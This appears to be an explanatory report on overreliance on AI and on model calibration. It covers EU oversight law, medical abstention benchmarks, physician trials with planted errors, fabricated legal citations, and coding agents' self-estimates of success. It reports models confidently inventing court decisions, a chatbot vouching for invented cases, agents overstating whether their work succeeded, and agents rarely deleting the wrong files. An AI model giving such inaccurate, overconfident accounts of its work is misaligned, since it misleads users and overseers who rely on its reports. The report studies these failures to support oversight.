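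Designs that lead people to outside evidence, or make them think before they accept an answer, look more promising. The review in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when the source only weakly supports the answer. It also says that cognitive forcing, such as having people answer before they see the AI's answer, may reduce overreliance but require more effort.

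Answering first probably helps most when the reviewer knows something about the question. Most of these participants were laypeople given questions chosen to be too hard for them, so they knew little that could help them check a fluent answer. Trials with physicians give a better idea of what expertise adds.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

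- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 26 requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

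These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in the high-risk areas that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. An ordinary chatbot that answers factual questions usually isn't classed as high-risk.

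Kim and colleagues described the draft of Article 14 as requiring developers to find and evaluate ways to prevent overreliance. The adopted text requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system. It sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch and doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. A provider could try to meet the awareness requirement with training and a permanent warning, but there is only weak evidence that warnings help people tell wrong answers from right ones. A more direct test would be to plant known errors among the system's outputs, including some stated with high confidence, and count how many the reviewers catch.

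## Evidence from medicine, law and autonomous work

A wrong diagnosis, an invented precedent in a court filing or a faulty change to a company's software usually does more harm than a wrong answer to a trivia question. Most of the evidence on how models handle uncertainty in such work comes from benchmarks, which score models on prepared tasks. A few randomized trials show how physicians use a model's advice, and case reports describe single failures without showing how common they are. Almost all of these studies tested finished models, so they measure performance without isolating the effect of human feedback training.

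### Medical questions without a right answer

MetaMedQA, a benchmark that Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether a model can identify medical questions it can't answer. It has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, mostly in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each offers four ordinary answers, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choice is an ordinary answer for 1,096 questions, "None of the above" for 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162. Of those 162 questions, 100 are about an organ that doesn't exist. They come from an older benchmark, Glianorex, which *Medmarks* (2026) lists among MetaMedQA's sources.

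Newer models have since taken the test. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran it on GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, and on Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to the options it receives. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) has results for two other OpenAI models. The last two columns show how often each model chose the right option on the two kinds of trick question:

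| Model | Hint in the prompt | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | – | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warning that some questions may have no answer | – | 44 to 52% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Asked whether it needs more information | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Asked whether it needs more information | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | 73.9% | 8.6% |
| Jev | None | 53.9% | 10.5% |

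The newer GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" far less often than GPT-5.5. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this gap, since GPT-4o improved by more than 40 points when its prompt included a warning. The small open models in Moon's study also responded much more to the wording of the offer to abstain than to the stated penalty. For patients and doctors, the result without a warning matters more, because someone who asks a flawed question usually doesn't know that it is flawed.

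The scoring is somewhat strict. Jev answered 38 of the questions about the imaginary organ with "None of the above", which is defensible but counts as an error. If either of the two cautious options counted as correct, Jev's score on the 162 questions would rise from 10.5% to about 36%, but it still gave a definite answer to most of them.

A warning doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the right answer in 100 licensing questions with the option "none of the other answers is correct" and told the models in the prompt that this option might apply. Four recent models still chose a wrong answer 6 to 18% of the time, though they had answered 92 to 96% of the intact questions correctly. When Afrasyab deleted the description of the patient and offered "not enough information" instead, they chose a definite answer 10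 to 20% of the time.

That last figure rose to between 86 and 92% with a different set of exam questions. Those questions were short, and the models could often answer them from the text left after the deletions, so the high figure mostly reflects a badly built test. Any benchmark that removes information by deleting text has this weakness.

### Whether calibration carries over to medicine

A good average calibration score can hide poor calibration in particular subjects. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

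With only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone produces some calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would get an ECE of about 0.02 if all its answers fell into one bin, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over four. The result for skin diseases is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, while the one for preventive medicine is clearly worse. Boie and colleagues did not control for how hard the questions were or whether they asked for facts or opinions, so the specialty itself may not be the cause of the difference.

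Accuracy was also a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy (90.4%) but came fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate at 88.6% and had the lowest ECE, 0.060. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.127.

On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.146, much of which seems to come from its failure to recognize unanswerable questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report 237 errors. Based on the model's accuracy in each group, 148 of these were on questions whose correct answer was "I don't know", 30 on those with "None of the above", and only 59 on the 1,096 ordinary questions. The model gave a probability of at least 90% for three quarters of its errors. It would have looked much better calibrated on a test with only answerable questions.

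Jev is the closest thing here to evidence about training. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, used reinforcement learning to make its probabilities match observed frequencies rather than to make it produce text that people prefer. The table compares Jev with GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, PubMedQA (judging whether a research paper's abstract supports a claim) and DiagnosisArena (difficult published cases).

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Jev / GPT-6 Sol | ECE, Jev / GPT-6 Sol | AUROC, Jev / GPT-6 Sol |
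|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 74.8% / 82.7% | 0.063 / 0.146 | 0.85 / 0.80 |
| PubMedQA | 78.4% / 78.2% | 0.141 / 0.141 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
| DiagnosisArena | 59.8% / 82.4% | 0.105 / 0.084 | 0.65 / 0.77 |

Jev was better calibrated only on the exam questions, where its probabilities needed less correction. Its answers with at least 90% probability were right 93% of the time, against 86% for GPT-6 Sol. But a hospital that accepted the more confident half of each model's answers to these questions would have found about 94% of them right for either model. Although GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were too high, it was more accurate and ranked its answers well enough for a stricter threshold to make up for that.

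On DiagnosisArena, Jev's answers at that level of confidence were right only 76% of the time. This fits the experiments in which calibration training carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. Jev also differs from GPT-6 Sol in design and knowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Jev's training. But it shows that a model trained for calibrated probabilities instead of human approval can still fail to choose "I don't know".

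Both models also had trouble with inconclusive evidence. Experts had labelled 55 of the PubMedQA questions "maybe", and Jev and GPT-6 Sol each chose that answer for only about a quarter of them.

### Conversations with missing information

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, uses open-ended health conversations, which are closer to how patients usually talk to a chatbot than multiple-choice questions are. It grades replies against criteria written by physicians, including criteria for responding under uncertainty. Afrasyab found that recent models met 91 to 98% of the weighted criteria on the first 50 conversations from the benchmark's consensus subset. The sample is small, but scores this high leave little room to tell good models apart on that subset.

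Afrasyab then deleted the second half of the user's last message in each conversation. A good reply would now point out what was missing, ask about it or qualify the advice. Language models judged whether each reply did so or gave a confident answer as if nothing were missing:

| Model | Criteria met, full conversation | Overconfident replies, judged by GPT-5.5 | Overconfident replies, judged by other companies' models |
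|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93% | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 14% | 30% |

The two models with the best scores on full conversations were the most likely to overcommit when information was missing, at least when no model judged its own company's replies. The comparison covered only four models, too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.5 looked twice as cautious when it graded its own replies, partly because it was the most lenient judge on average.

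Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One accepted 52% as suitably cautious and the other 70%, while the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four AI judges had approved.

If a developer used these judges for AI feedback, training would reward some replies that at least one clinician considered overconfident. But the two clinicians disagreed on 26% of the replies, so a reward based on expert ratings would also depend a good deal on which experts the developer hired. Afrasyab didn't train a model on either set of judgements, so the experiment doesn't show whether clinicians' feedback would produce a more cautious model.

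The deletions were crude. Of the 33 different prompts behind the graded replies, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were administrative tasks such as rewriting a text. But on the replies where Afrasyab considered the missing information necessary for a clinical decision, the gap between the AI judges and the human majority was 29 points instead of 21. Afrasyab was also one of the three people whose grades determined the majority verdict.

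### Physicians who receive wrong advice

In the general user experiments, most participants knew too little to catch an error. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial with people who should be able to catch one. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with errors the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

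*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Adjusted difference | −14.0 points | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the share of correct diagnoses in those cases fell by about 37 points. The fall is large considering that using the AI was optional and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

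The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also compared wrong advice with right advice, without varying how confident the advice sounded. It therefore shows that expertise and a training course don't reliably protect physicians from wrong advice, but it doesn't show that a better-calibrated chatbot would.

A second randomized trial comes closer to that question. In it, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 about six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The researchers tested the two cues together, so the trial doesn't show which helped. The ratings came from three models of different families, not from ChatGPT's own confidence.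 The result is therefore stronger evidence for using an independent checker than for trusting a model's estimate of itself.

### Invented case law

In law, a chatbot's answer often relies on earlier court decisions, and a model that doesn't know a suitable one can make one up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a benchmark study by Dahl and colleagues (2024) in which leading models of the time invented citations and court decisions and presented them with complete confidence. The models tested are now outdated.

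The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and had, in effect, treated its confident answer that they were as verification.

Court decisions about fabricated citations can't give an error rate. They include only the fabrications that an opponent or a judge noticed, and there is no count of filings in which a lawyer used a chatbot and the citations were sound. A rising number of decisions could mean that chatbots fabricate more citations, that more lawyers use chatbots, or that courts have started to look for fabrications.

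A brief can also cite a real decision that doesn't support its argument. This is harder to notice than an invented case, which a search in a legal database exposes within minutes, because someone has to read the decision. If lawyers rated a model's answers for training and checked only that the cases existed, the training would discourage inventions but could still reward a confident misreading of a real case. Thorough expert feedback might avoid this, but none of the evidence here tests it. The evidence also doesn't directly test whether good calibration on general questions carries over to law, and the differences between medical specialties are a reason not to assume it does.

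### Agents that estimate their own success

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a search program. Before handing it a task, a person may want to know how likely it is to succeed. A model that is well calibrated on single answers may still misjudge this. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and any mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. A model that gave the whole task a 95% chance would be badly overconfident.

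Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three benchmark experiments on models' awareness of their own capabilities in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In the first, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Estimates tended to improve with general ability only among the Claude models.

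The second experiment made failure costly. A model received nine offers of work in turn and could accept or decline each one. Success earned a dollar and failure lost one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which means that accepting everything and declining everything both earn nothing on average. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $b$ of those it can't, its expected profit per offer is

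$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, which stayed visible in the conversation. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, however. Its confidence was somewhat informative from the start, but a model that accepts nearly every offer can't use that information. In a made-up example, a model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the others earns 2.5 cents per offer, while one that accepts 65% and 35% earns 15 cents.

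These larger models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence. Better estimates would probably help them make better decisions about when to decline. Moon's small open models, by contrast, hardly used a probability even when the prompt supplied it.

In the third experiment, agents repaired real software and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues caution that calibration could improve quickly in later ones.

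*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished change. In one version, it had to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
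|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the reviewers, and may have made them slightly worse at telling success from failure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts reviewers from the task's difficulty. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC between methods are too small to be sure of.

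Doubt during the work was no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. The Sonnet models' estimates moved in the opposite direction in the earlier experiment. The cause is unclear because the two experiments used different models and tasks, and in this one a separate copy of the model judged the work.

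The search for bugs lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the true success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so a simple numerical correction could have had the same effect. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for failed solutions, but this difference could be due to chance.

Suppose a company lets an agent's work through without human review whenever the estimate is at least 70%. On average, the three models failed 72 of the 100 tasks. After an ordinary review, 72% of failures had an estimate that high, so about 52 faulty changes would go through. After a search for bugs, the share was 45%, or about 32 changes. The search raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents, which is cheap if it prevents even a few serious faults. The company would still miss a large share of the faulty changes.

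Having another company's model review the work may not help much either. When the three models predicted before each task whether the agent would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Neither study tested feedback from expert programmers or let the agents ask a person for help. Software tasks have an advantage over medicine and law because tests can often show whether the work succeeded. A developer could use those results to train an agent's estimates with a Brier penalty, as in RLCR, without needing expert ratings. But if a test wrongly rejected a correct solution, the training would penalize justified confidence.

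Even well-calibrated estimates of success would leave out some of the risk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Serrano and colleagues (2026), point out that frontier models can take some actions with very low probability, and that standard calibration measures miss these actions. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong files at each step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. An ECE averaged over all its steps would hardly change, so a developer would need to require human approval for irreversible actions, however confident the agent is.
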